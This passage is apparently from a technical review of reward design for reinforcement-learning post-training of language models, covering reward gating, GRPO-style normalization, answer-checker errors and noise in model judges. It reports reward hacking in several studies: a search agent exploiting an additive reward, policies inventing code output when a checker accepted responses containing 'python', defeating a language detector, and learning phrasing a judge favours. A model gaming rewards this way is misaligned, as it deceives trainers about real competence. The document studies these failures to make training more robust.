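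Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), working outside NVIDIA, also report that normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, worked better than applying GRPO to the sum of the rewards. In *BalCapRL*, they trained models to describe images, using graded rewards for accuracy, completeness and language quality.

### Gating one reward on another

Gating means a response receives one reward only if it also earns another. A format-first scheme rewards correctness only when the format is right, and a correctness-first scheme rewards format only when the answer is correct.

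As an example, take a group of eight in which two answers are correct and four responses follow the format. Each reward is worth 1. The table gives each response's total reward, followed by its GRPO advantage:

| Response | Number | Additive | Format-first | Correctness-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 2 (+1.89) | 2 (+1.98) | 2 (+2.33) |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 1 (+0.38) | 0 (−0.90) | 1 (+0.90) |
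| Wrong, right format | 3 | 1 (+0.38) | 1 (+0.54) | 0 (−0.54) |
| Wrong, wrong format | 3 | 0 (−1.13) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.54) |

The additive scheme reinforces a wrong answer in the right format as much as a correct answer in the wrong format. The format-first scheme discourages the correct answer that breaks the format and reinforces three wrong answers. Only the correctness-first scheme reinforces both correct answers and discourages all the wrong ones.

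Lowering the format weight to 0.1 fixes most of this in the additive scheme. The advantages become +1.84, +1.61, −0.46 and −0.69, in the order of the table. But in an all-wrong group, the weight cancels under both the additive and format-first schemes. With correctness-first gating, every response in such a group earns 0, so the group has no effect and the policy cannot learn the format from problems it never solves. In an all-correct group, the format weight still cancels.

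Any system whose checker reads only boxed or tagged answers uses a format-first scheme. In *FEVO*, Pang and colleagues made the rule explicit and did not check the answer when the format was wrong. They also dropped questions for which the policy's answers were all correct or all incorrect, which removes the groups where format alone would decide the update. They did not compare their scheme with another.

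A correctness-first gate can help when an additive reward is easy to exploit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching a text collection. Its reward was a score for the answer plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed actions. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit.

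Verma then multiplied all the secondary rewards by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (secondary rewards and penalties)

F1 measures the overlap between the answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped.

This smooth gate lets the secondary rewards distinguish between answers that are only partly right. Verma prefers it to an on-off rule for a different reason, that it keeps the reward differentiable, but this reason is not valid because the policy gradient never uses the derivative of the reward.

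A quality reward can also depend on a format condition. Ye and colleagues reward the language quality of an image description only if its length is within a set range relative to a reference. They chose this rule over a steady length penalty, which could push the model toward the reference's length too early in training.

### Lower weights and gates compared

*GDPO* tested whether a lower weight or a gate was better at making a policy prioritize accuracy over length. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 1.3 points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. The pattern was similar under GRPO and GDPO, and GDPO preserves the weights, so cancellation cannot be the main explanation.

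The researchers attribute this to the policy maximizing the easier reward first, which a moderate weight w on the length reward may not prevent. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 40% of the time with long reasoning and 10% of the time within the length limit. With additive rewards, a long response earns 0.4 on average and a short one earns 0.1 + w, so short responses earn more at any weight above 0.3, including 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If only correct responses can earn the length reward, a short response earns 0.1 × (1 + w) on average, and w would have to exceed 3 for short responses to earn more.

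The gate had a much larger effect in the experiment. These are the AIME results for the same model, with a length weight of 1:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, additive | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, additive | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% and left GRPO's unchanged at 68.3%. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses, which made the weight usable for controlling response length.

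On programming problems, the researchers combined a test pass rate, a gated length reward and a reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's on all four benchmarks, and fewer of its programs were too long or had errors.

### Evidence against separate normalization

Verma tried four variants of separate normalization on the search agent, and none did better than the single gated reward. The first normalized the five rewards separately and failed to improve. The second used rewards for search strategy and was unstable. The third added gates to those rewards and ran out of memory around step 213 without learning anything. The fourth limited how much each reward could contribute and had also learned nothing when it stopped around step 250. Verma calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method, although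 both normalize each reward within the group before adding the rewards together.

Verma argues that giving every reward the same variance dilutes correctness, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose half of the responses are correct, seven in eight follow the format, and the two rewards are uncorrelated. Format then accounts for 30% of the variance in GRPO's total reward. Normalizing the rewards separately and weighting them equally raises that share to 50%. With five uncorrelated rewards treated this way, correctness would account for only 20%. A designer can counteract this by giving correctness a larger weight, so the problem may lie in the choice of weights.

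A second argument against normalizing the rewards separately is that they are correlated, so their advantages conflict. For example, an attempt with more searches may earn a higher reward for supporting its answer but a lower one for efficiency. The same conflict exists when the rewards are added before normalization, so it does not explain why separate normalization would do worse.

The comparison is weak evidence because the successful run also used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the policy's randomness, and because Verma gives no best score for any of the four variants. Gating and separate normalization can be used together, and NVIDIA's best AIME result for the 7-billion-parameter model came from using both.

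Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, take correlation into account in a different way. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which a reward with a large numerical range can dominate. In their example of four responses and three rewards, one reward accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, even though the other two are almost perfectly correlated with each other. CorrGRPO keeps the total reward R but replaces the standard deviation:

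Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, and leaves out rewards that do not vary in the group. Two uncorrelated rewards give a denominator of √2, and two perfectly correlated ones give 2. In an all-wrong group where only the format varies, the denominator is 1, so the weight does not cancel and the advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO.

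CorrGRPO rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it cannot separate responses with equal totals as GDPO sometimes can. Hu and colleagues nevertheless got better results with it on programming. They used seven rewards, including a format reward with a weight of 0.05, and averaged the share of problems solved in one attempt over four benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
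|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only for the largest model. CorrGRPO had the highest average at every model size, but it did not lead on every benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 10.3% of the problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 13.1% with GRPO. The main comparisons do not include Dr. GRPO, so CorrGRPO's gains could come from dropping the usual division rather than from the correlations.

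The formula can also produce very large advantages when rewards conflict. Suppose the only correct response in a group of eight breaks the format and the seven wrong ones follow it. Correctness and format then have a correlation of −1, so the correlations add up to 0 and the denominator contains only the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a format weight of 0.1, the correct response is 0.79 above the mean, so its advantage would be enormous unless the trainer caps it.

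## Errors in extracting and checking answers

The correctness reward is only as reliable as the checker that assigns it, however a designer weights or gates the rewards. A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. In mathematics, rule-based checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

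### From the response to the verdict

A checker for mathematics usually starts by extracting the final answer from the response. It then normalizes the answer, removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and checks whether the result equals the reference answer.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, uses a typical extraction rule. It takes the content of the last box in the response. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "answer is", and if that is missing too, it takes the last line that contains text. Each step can lose a correct answer:

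| Step | Correct answer in the response | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Answer: 24", followed by a closing remark | The rule extracts the closing remark |
| Extraction | 24 in a box, then an intermediate result of 4 in another box | The rule extracts the 4 |
| Normalization | 1/2 followed by a period | The period remains part of the answer |
| Normalization | "24 integers" | The unit remains part of the answer |
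| Comparison | 0.5 when the reference is 1/2 | The two strings differ |
| Comparison | The set {2, 1} when the reference is {1, 2} | The elements are in a different order |

Symbolic algebra software can confirm that 12/36 equals 1/3, but it may crash or time out on an unusual expression. If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect comparison gives the wrong result.

To measure how much normalization helps, Xin had annotators label 5,556 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Exact string matching agreed with the labels 75.9% of the time. Removing differences in spacing and LaTeX commands before matching raised agreement to 89.5%. For fractions, agreement rose from 72.0% to 95.3%, but for answers with units it stayed at 60.3%. A method that parsed the number agreed with the labels on all 340 answers with units. The sample deliberately included cases where the methods disagreed,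 so these figures don't give the error rate in an ordinary batch.

### An audit of four checkers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured errors without human labels. The method rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a period. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, this is certainly a false negative. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, reveal false positives in the same way. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The scores count only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is meant to handle:

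| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math family | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify library, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify library, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

The cascade accepted every equivalent answer it could process, and all its failures were crashes or timeouts. If a trainer gives a reward of 0 when there is no verdict, a crash or timeout has the same effect as a rejection.

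Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting. It rejected 1/2 when a period or line break followed. Fixing only the whitespace and punctuation failures would have let it accept 98.6% of the rewrites.

However, the 93.0% depends on the choice of rewrites. About half of the test cases for the default setting were changes to whitespace or punctuation, and the default setting rejected 37.2% of them. It also rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, but those made up only 2% of the cases. The results also depend on the choice of reference answers, 2,000 of which were synthetic. Without these, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the two best checkers swapped ranks.

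Policies may rarely write answers in the forms that cause checking errors. In the other study, Xin scored 24,998 groups of eight responses with four rule-based methods, not the same four as in the audit. The average reward was 24.7% with exact string matching and 26.3% with the most permissive method, so exact matching rejected about 6% of the answers that the permissive method accepted. Switching between any two methods reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

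The audit also found that the cascade accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is large. It accepts any number whose relative error is at most 0.0001, so 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000. In the tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward. The other three checkers rejected them all. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, so a policy trained with the cascade could receive full reward for a typical mistake whenever the count is large. The average error rate of 16.0% on these tests does not show that the errors depend on the size of the reference.

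### How random errors weaken the update

The simplest model of checker errors treats them as random. The checker accepts each wrong response with probability ρ⁺, the false positive rate, and rejects each correct one with probability ρ⁻, the false negative rate. The expected reward is then 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct response and ρ⁺ for a wrong one. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With a success rate of p, the average observed reward is

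p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + Jp

Subtracting this baseline gives the expected advantages before any division by the standard deviation:

correct response: (1 − ρ⁻) − (ρ⁺ + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong response: ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + Jp) = −Jp

With a perfect checker, the expected advantages of correct and incorrect answers would be 1 − p and −p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Random errors multiply both by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Dr. GRPO's expected update is therefore also multiplied by J, and its direction is unchanged as long as J is positive. A checker with a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives has J = 0.896, so the expected update is about a tenth smaller.

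GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the factor then becomes J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the intended rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. For large groups and an error rate of 10.4%, this gives:

| Success rate | Only false negatives | Only false positives |
|---|---|---|
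| 5% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.94 |

False negatives are therefore most harmful on easy prompts, and false positives on hard ones. In these cases, the errors increase a standard deviation that would otherwise be small, so GRPO does not give the prompts the extra weight they would normally get.

*Rate or Fate?* applies this model to a whole training run. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong response eventually falls to zero, however noisy the checker. If J is zero, the probability has no systematic trend, and if J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate. When J is positive, checker errors affect only the speed of learning, but the slowdown can still be severe near the end of training. Late in training, doubling the training time cuts the remaining failures to a quarter with a perfect checker, but only to half if the checker produces any false negatives.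 In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, errors also lower the final success rate, because they weaken the reward but not the penalty's pull toward the reference model. The predicted loss can be tiny. For a single prompt, and a reward that isn't divided by its standard deviation, the optimal policy's odds of success are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(J/β), where J is the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, J is 0.5 and β is 0.04, the final success rate is above 99.99%. The penalty alone is therefore unlikely to explain large losses in real training.

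### Wrong rejections within a group

J describes the average update, but errors also add gradient noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement by Cai and colleagues, who found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Suppose that all eight responses in a group are correct. They should all earn 1 and contribute nothing to the update. If errors are independent, the probability that the checker rejects at least one of them is

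1 − 0.896⁸ = 0.58

Most often the checker rejects exactly one response, which happens in 39% of such groups. GRPO then treats that response as if it were the only wrong answer, giving it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, so the update discourages all of the reasoning in the rejected response.

If the rejection is random, such updates cancel out over many groups and only add noise. If something in the text causes the rejection, such as a period inside the box, the updates train the policy to avoid that form, so the checker acts as an unintended format reward.

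The checker's errors within a group may not be independent, since the answer often appears in the same form in responses to the same prompt. If the checker misjudges a fraction in one response, it will probably misjudge the same fraction in the other seven. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.530 between errors in the same group. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight responses then provide as much information about the checker's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70 independent ones.

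For the same error rate of 10.4%, correlation changes what happens to eight correct responses. The last column assumes that the error rate varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a common model for clustered errors:

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.530 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight accepted | 42% | 76% |
| Some accepted and some rejected | 58% | 22% |
| Exactly one rejected | 39% | 7% |
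| All eight rejected | almost 0% | 2% |

Correlated checking errors make spurious disagreement between rewards less common, but they can remove a prompt from training altogether. If the policy solves a prompt half the time and the checker rejects every correct answer because of its form, all the rewards are 0. Sampling more responses does not help, because the checker rejects that form every time.

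The estimate of 0.530 probably overstates how much real errors cluster. Xin did not separate the correlation from the effect of prompt difficulty and does not explain how the calculation identified errors without human labels. If the calculation counted every rejection as an error, eight wrong responses to a hard problem would look like eight correlated errors. A single number also describes the correlation poorly, because it was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.59 for other symbolic expressions.

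### Delay, plateau and collapse

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. Systematic errors depend on some other feature, such as a word or a layout, so the policy can learn to avoid or exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared both types in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding them to a perfect checker.

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The exact answer is always known, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the faulty reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. The table gives accuracy on 500 other problems after training:

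| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
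| Rejects correct responses without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected formulas on their own line, the policy first stopped writing them and then learned the arithmetic normally. Egashira and colleagues describe the final results as similar to those of clean training. This fits Qwen, but OLMo ended 13.5 points below clean training when the checker rejected half of the correct answers at random, and 8.9 points below when it required a formula on its own line. Longer training might have closed these gaps.

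In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost no response earned a reward at first. Qwen eventually learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector fail. Both then improved at the task.

Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned a reward after about 50 steps. In almost every group, all responses then received the same reward, and learning stalled. Training of an instruction-tuned Qwen model stalled even with a tolerance of 0.0001, the value used in the cascade that Xin audited, and collapsed with larger tolerances.

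The two trigger words had different effects because the policy usually did the arithmetic correctly after writing "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote code and invented the output. For the problem above, it answered −33.05 instead of 79.637.

If a checker's only errors are false negatives, every response it accepts is correct, so the policy can raise its reward only by giving correct answers in a form the checker accepts. If the checker accepts no form of the correct answer, for example on a whole category of problems, the policy cannot raise its reward on those problems. If the checker makes a false positive that the policy can reproduce at will, the policy can earn the maximum reward without solving anything.

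The error rate at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the rule for approximate answers to accept errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This produced fewer false positives at first but worse final results, especially for OLMo. J does not predict the outcomes either. If very few responses contain "python" at the start, J is close to 1, yet training can still collapse.

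### Conditional advantage

To predict which false positives cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

Here A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so A* is +1 for these and −1 for the others. If three responses contain "Certainly" and two of those are correct, C is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If two contain "python" and both are wrong, C is −1.

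A checker that accepts "python" would reward six responses in this group: the four correct ones and the two with "python". Each of the six would get an advantage of +0.58, and the other two would get −1.73. The update would therefore reinforce the invented outputs as strongly as the correct solutions. An untrained policy solves about 20% of the problems, so it gets far more reward on average by writing "python" than by attempting the arithmetic.

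The researchers tested this idea by training OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one run for each. These four illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

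A trigger with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct solutions until every response contains it, and then learning stops. A trigger with a negative one causes a collapse if it is common enough at the start. When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. If a trigger with a negative conditional advantage is rare, training on correct answers usually removes it before it can spread. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced "python", so that trigger did no harm.

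Calculating conditional advantage requires correct verdicts, so a designer would have to label a sample of responses by hand. The designer would also need to know which features to examine.

False positives cannot be detected from the rewards alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, the training records have the same distribution, so no test of those records can distinguish the cases. Finding out which accepted answers are correct requires information from outside the checker, such as a manual audit. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the update, which reduced false positives and raised correctness in their experiments.

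### Why studies disagree about noise

Some researchers conclude that training tolerates a large amount of noise, and others that noise ruins it. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Their survey includes these examples:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Flipped rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors |
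| Flipped rewards on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Flipped rewards for up to 15% of whole groups | Best validation reward within 2 points of clean training |
| Flipped rewards for 10% of single responses | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| The model's own wrong answers as references for all questions | Average loss of 9.8 points on five benchmarks |
| Incomplete tests for programs | Training reward 8.4 points too high, almost no change in accuracy on new problems |

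Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions leaves an average J of 0.2, so the model still learns from the net signal. At 50%, J is 0 and learning stops, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at J = 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning, so the outcome also depends on the model.

Flipping the rewards of single responses is probably worse than flipping those of whole groups, because a single flip in a unanimous group creates the spurious disagreement described above. When all eight rewards flip together, a unanimous group stays unanimous and still contributes nothing.

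Wrong reference answers do more damage when they come from the model itself, because training then rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. By contrast, the errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) came from incomplete tests that missed bugs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the errors were concentrated in certain programming problems and did not become more common during training.

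At the same J, false positives tend to do more harm than false negatives. In *Rate or Fate?*, training with a checker at J = 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when its errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker. The problems were hard for the model, and in the formula for GRPO, false positives weaken the update most on hard prompts. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also found false positives more harmful when the policy supplies its own rewards. Correcting half of them raised accuracy from 57.6% to 83.1%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%.

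Random errors can also lower the final result when training time is limited. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips. The largest loss came from a checker with J = 0.1, which the theory predicts would slow learning to roughly a tenth of normal speed. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

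More computation does not necessarily make up for errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with injected errors and increased the number of responses per prompt, but the gap in accuracy remained. This is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate" than it seems, because sampling more responses reduces noise but does not remove the factor J. The theory predicts recovery with longer training, which is a different use of computation.

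All these conclusions rest mainly on Qwen models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used one.

### Better normalization and a second check

Fixing the checker is the remedy that requires the least computation. Removing line breaks and final periods before the comparison adds almost none, and it would have prevented most of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting in the audit. But looser rules can create false positives. Comparing integers exactly and allowing a numerical tolerance only for decimals would avoid the cascade's off-by-one errors.

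Each form of answer could also have its own checker. Xin selected the most accurate of five checkers for each form and reached 97.1% agreement with human labels. However, the method covered only 55.6% of the sample. Accuracy could also be lower on new answers, because Xin chose the checkers using the same labels used to test them.

Another remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. One such model, TinyV from Xu and colleagues, has 1.5 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. In another study, combining rules with a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

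Rechecking can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it reduces false negatives at the risk of new false positives. Suppose the rules reject 10.4% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. In the measurements by Cai and colleagues, a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If that model rechecked the rejections and its errors were independent of the rules' errors, the combined rates would be:

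| | False negatives | False positives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Rules, then the language model | 1.7% | 33.6% | 0.65 |

The second check improves J only if the model accepts fewer than about 8.7% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi could not find a false positive rate for TinyV. Even a low rate may be dangerous if the policy can learn what the model accepts. A model can also give different verdicts on the same answer.

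Using a perfect checker occasionally can limit the damage from false positives. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued mostly recovered, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Corrections based on known error rates

If the error rates are known, the trainer can adjust the observed reward r̃ so that its expected value equals the intended reward:

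r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, a correct response earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested this correction on GSM8K with learned reward models as checkers. They first estimated the error rates on 20% of the training problems, a step that required answers known to be correct or wrong. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2% in the best case. A small Qwen model gained about 2.3 points with either reward model. On programming problems, the two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

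These gains probably do not come from removing errors. Subtracting the group mean cancels ρ⁺, so for Dr. GRPO the correction only divides every advantage by J. If error rates are the same for all prompts, this is equivalent to strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty and taking larger steps. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe a related correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate. In one test with injected errors, the corrected Llama run reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training with a perfect checker, which suggests that the original learning rate was too low or the KL penalty too strong. Comparing the correction with a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty would help to settle this.

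In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction completely, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of the true one. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. They also tested the correction without the new standard deviation, which should give the same advantages as ordinary GRPO. With the first reward model, this version reached 72.8% accuracy, 3.7 points below ordinary GRPO. If two equivalent methods can differ by that much, the gains of less than 3 points may be due to chance.

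Cai and colleagues also developed a correction that needs only the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that it estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model. When false negatives depended on format, it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real checkers the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. It did not help against wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when the true error rate was known. There is no evidence that either correction works against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

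### Truncated responses

A response that reaches the length limit has no final answer to extract, so it usually earns 0. If the reasoning was sound and only needed more tokens, this score is noise, and the update discourages every step of that reasoning.

Masking removes truncated responses from the update. In a group with four correct responses, two wrong ones and two truncated ones, counting the truncated responses as wrong gives advantages of +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the other four. If the trainer leaves the truncated responses out of both the group statistics and the update, the advantages become +0.71 for the correct responses and −1.41 for the wrong ones.

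Masking also removes the incentive to finish, because a policy isn't penalized for repeating itself until the limit and can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by never giving one. Gupta and Joshi cite *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* as finding that masking helps with short length limits but not with long ones. A likely reason is that a short limit cuts off many responses that were close to an answer, while a response still unfinished at a long limit is more often stuck.

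DAPO uses a soft penalty that starts before the length limit and grows as the response gets longer. For example, with a limit of 20,000 tokens, the penalty could rise steadily from 0 at 16,000 tokens to 1 at the limit. A correct response of 18,000 tokens would then earn 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty encourages the policy to finish earlier, so fewer responses are cut off, but sound reasoning that reaches the limit still gets the lowest reward.

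When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight of this penalty, just as it cancels a format weight, so training can strongly discourage even a response slightly over 16,000 tokens.

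## Noise in scores given by model judges

A rule-based checker normally gives the same verdict each time it checks the same answer, but a model judge's score often varies. The score can change when the judge evaluates the same response again, when a different model does the judging, or when the same content is worded differently.

### Repeats, other judges and rewording

To measure the effect of repetition, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, had three models grade the same 100 responses to finance and law tasks four times each, on a percentage scale:

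| Judge | Average standard deviation of a response's score | Responses with the same score all four times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.45 points | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.06 points | 62% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.42 points | 40% |

Some of this variation comes from random sampling of the judge's text. Greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks the most probable next token, removes the sampling. But with the judge used for training, it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with high-effort reasoning.

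Judges also apply the same rubric differently. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. One rubric required the response to respect a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response that argued for overriding the refusal, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96.

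A model judge's score can change when a response is reworded, even if the judge scores identical text consistently. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* took 60 travel plans for groups and rewrote each in 55 ways that kept all the facts. With greedy decoding, Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text the same score, but its scores across rewrites of the better plans for eight travelers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. In one case, changing only the order in which the plan discussed three travelers raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5. The responses in a training group always differ in wording, so this noise affects every comparison between them. A policy can also learn to use whichever order or phrasing the judge scores higher, just as it can learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors.

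### Separating judge noise from real differences

Suppose a judge decides whether each response meets one criterion, giving 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular response. Yin and colleagues split the variance of a verdict v into two parts:

Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) is the stable contrast between responses. E[q(1 − q)] is the judge noise within a response, averaged over responses. Averaging K independent verdicts on each response leaves the contrast unchanged and divides the noise by K. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from stable contrast:

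reliability = Var(q) / (Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/K)

Three criteria applied to a group of eight responses show the difference:

| Pass probabilities | Stable contrast | Judge noise | Total variance of one verdict | Reliability, 1 verdict | Reliability, 5 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1, four at 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Four at 0.8, four at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
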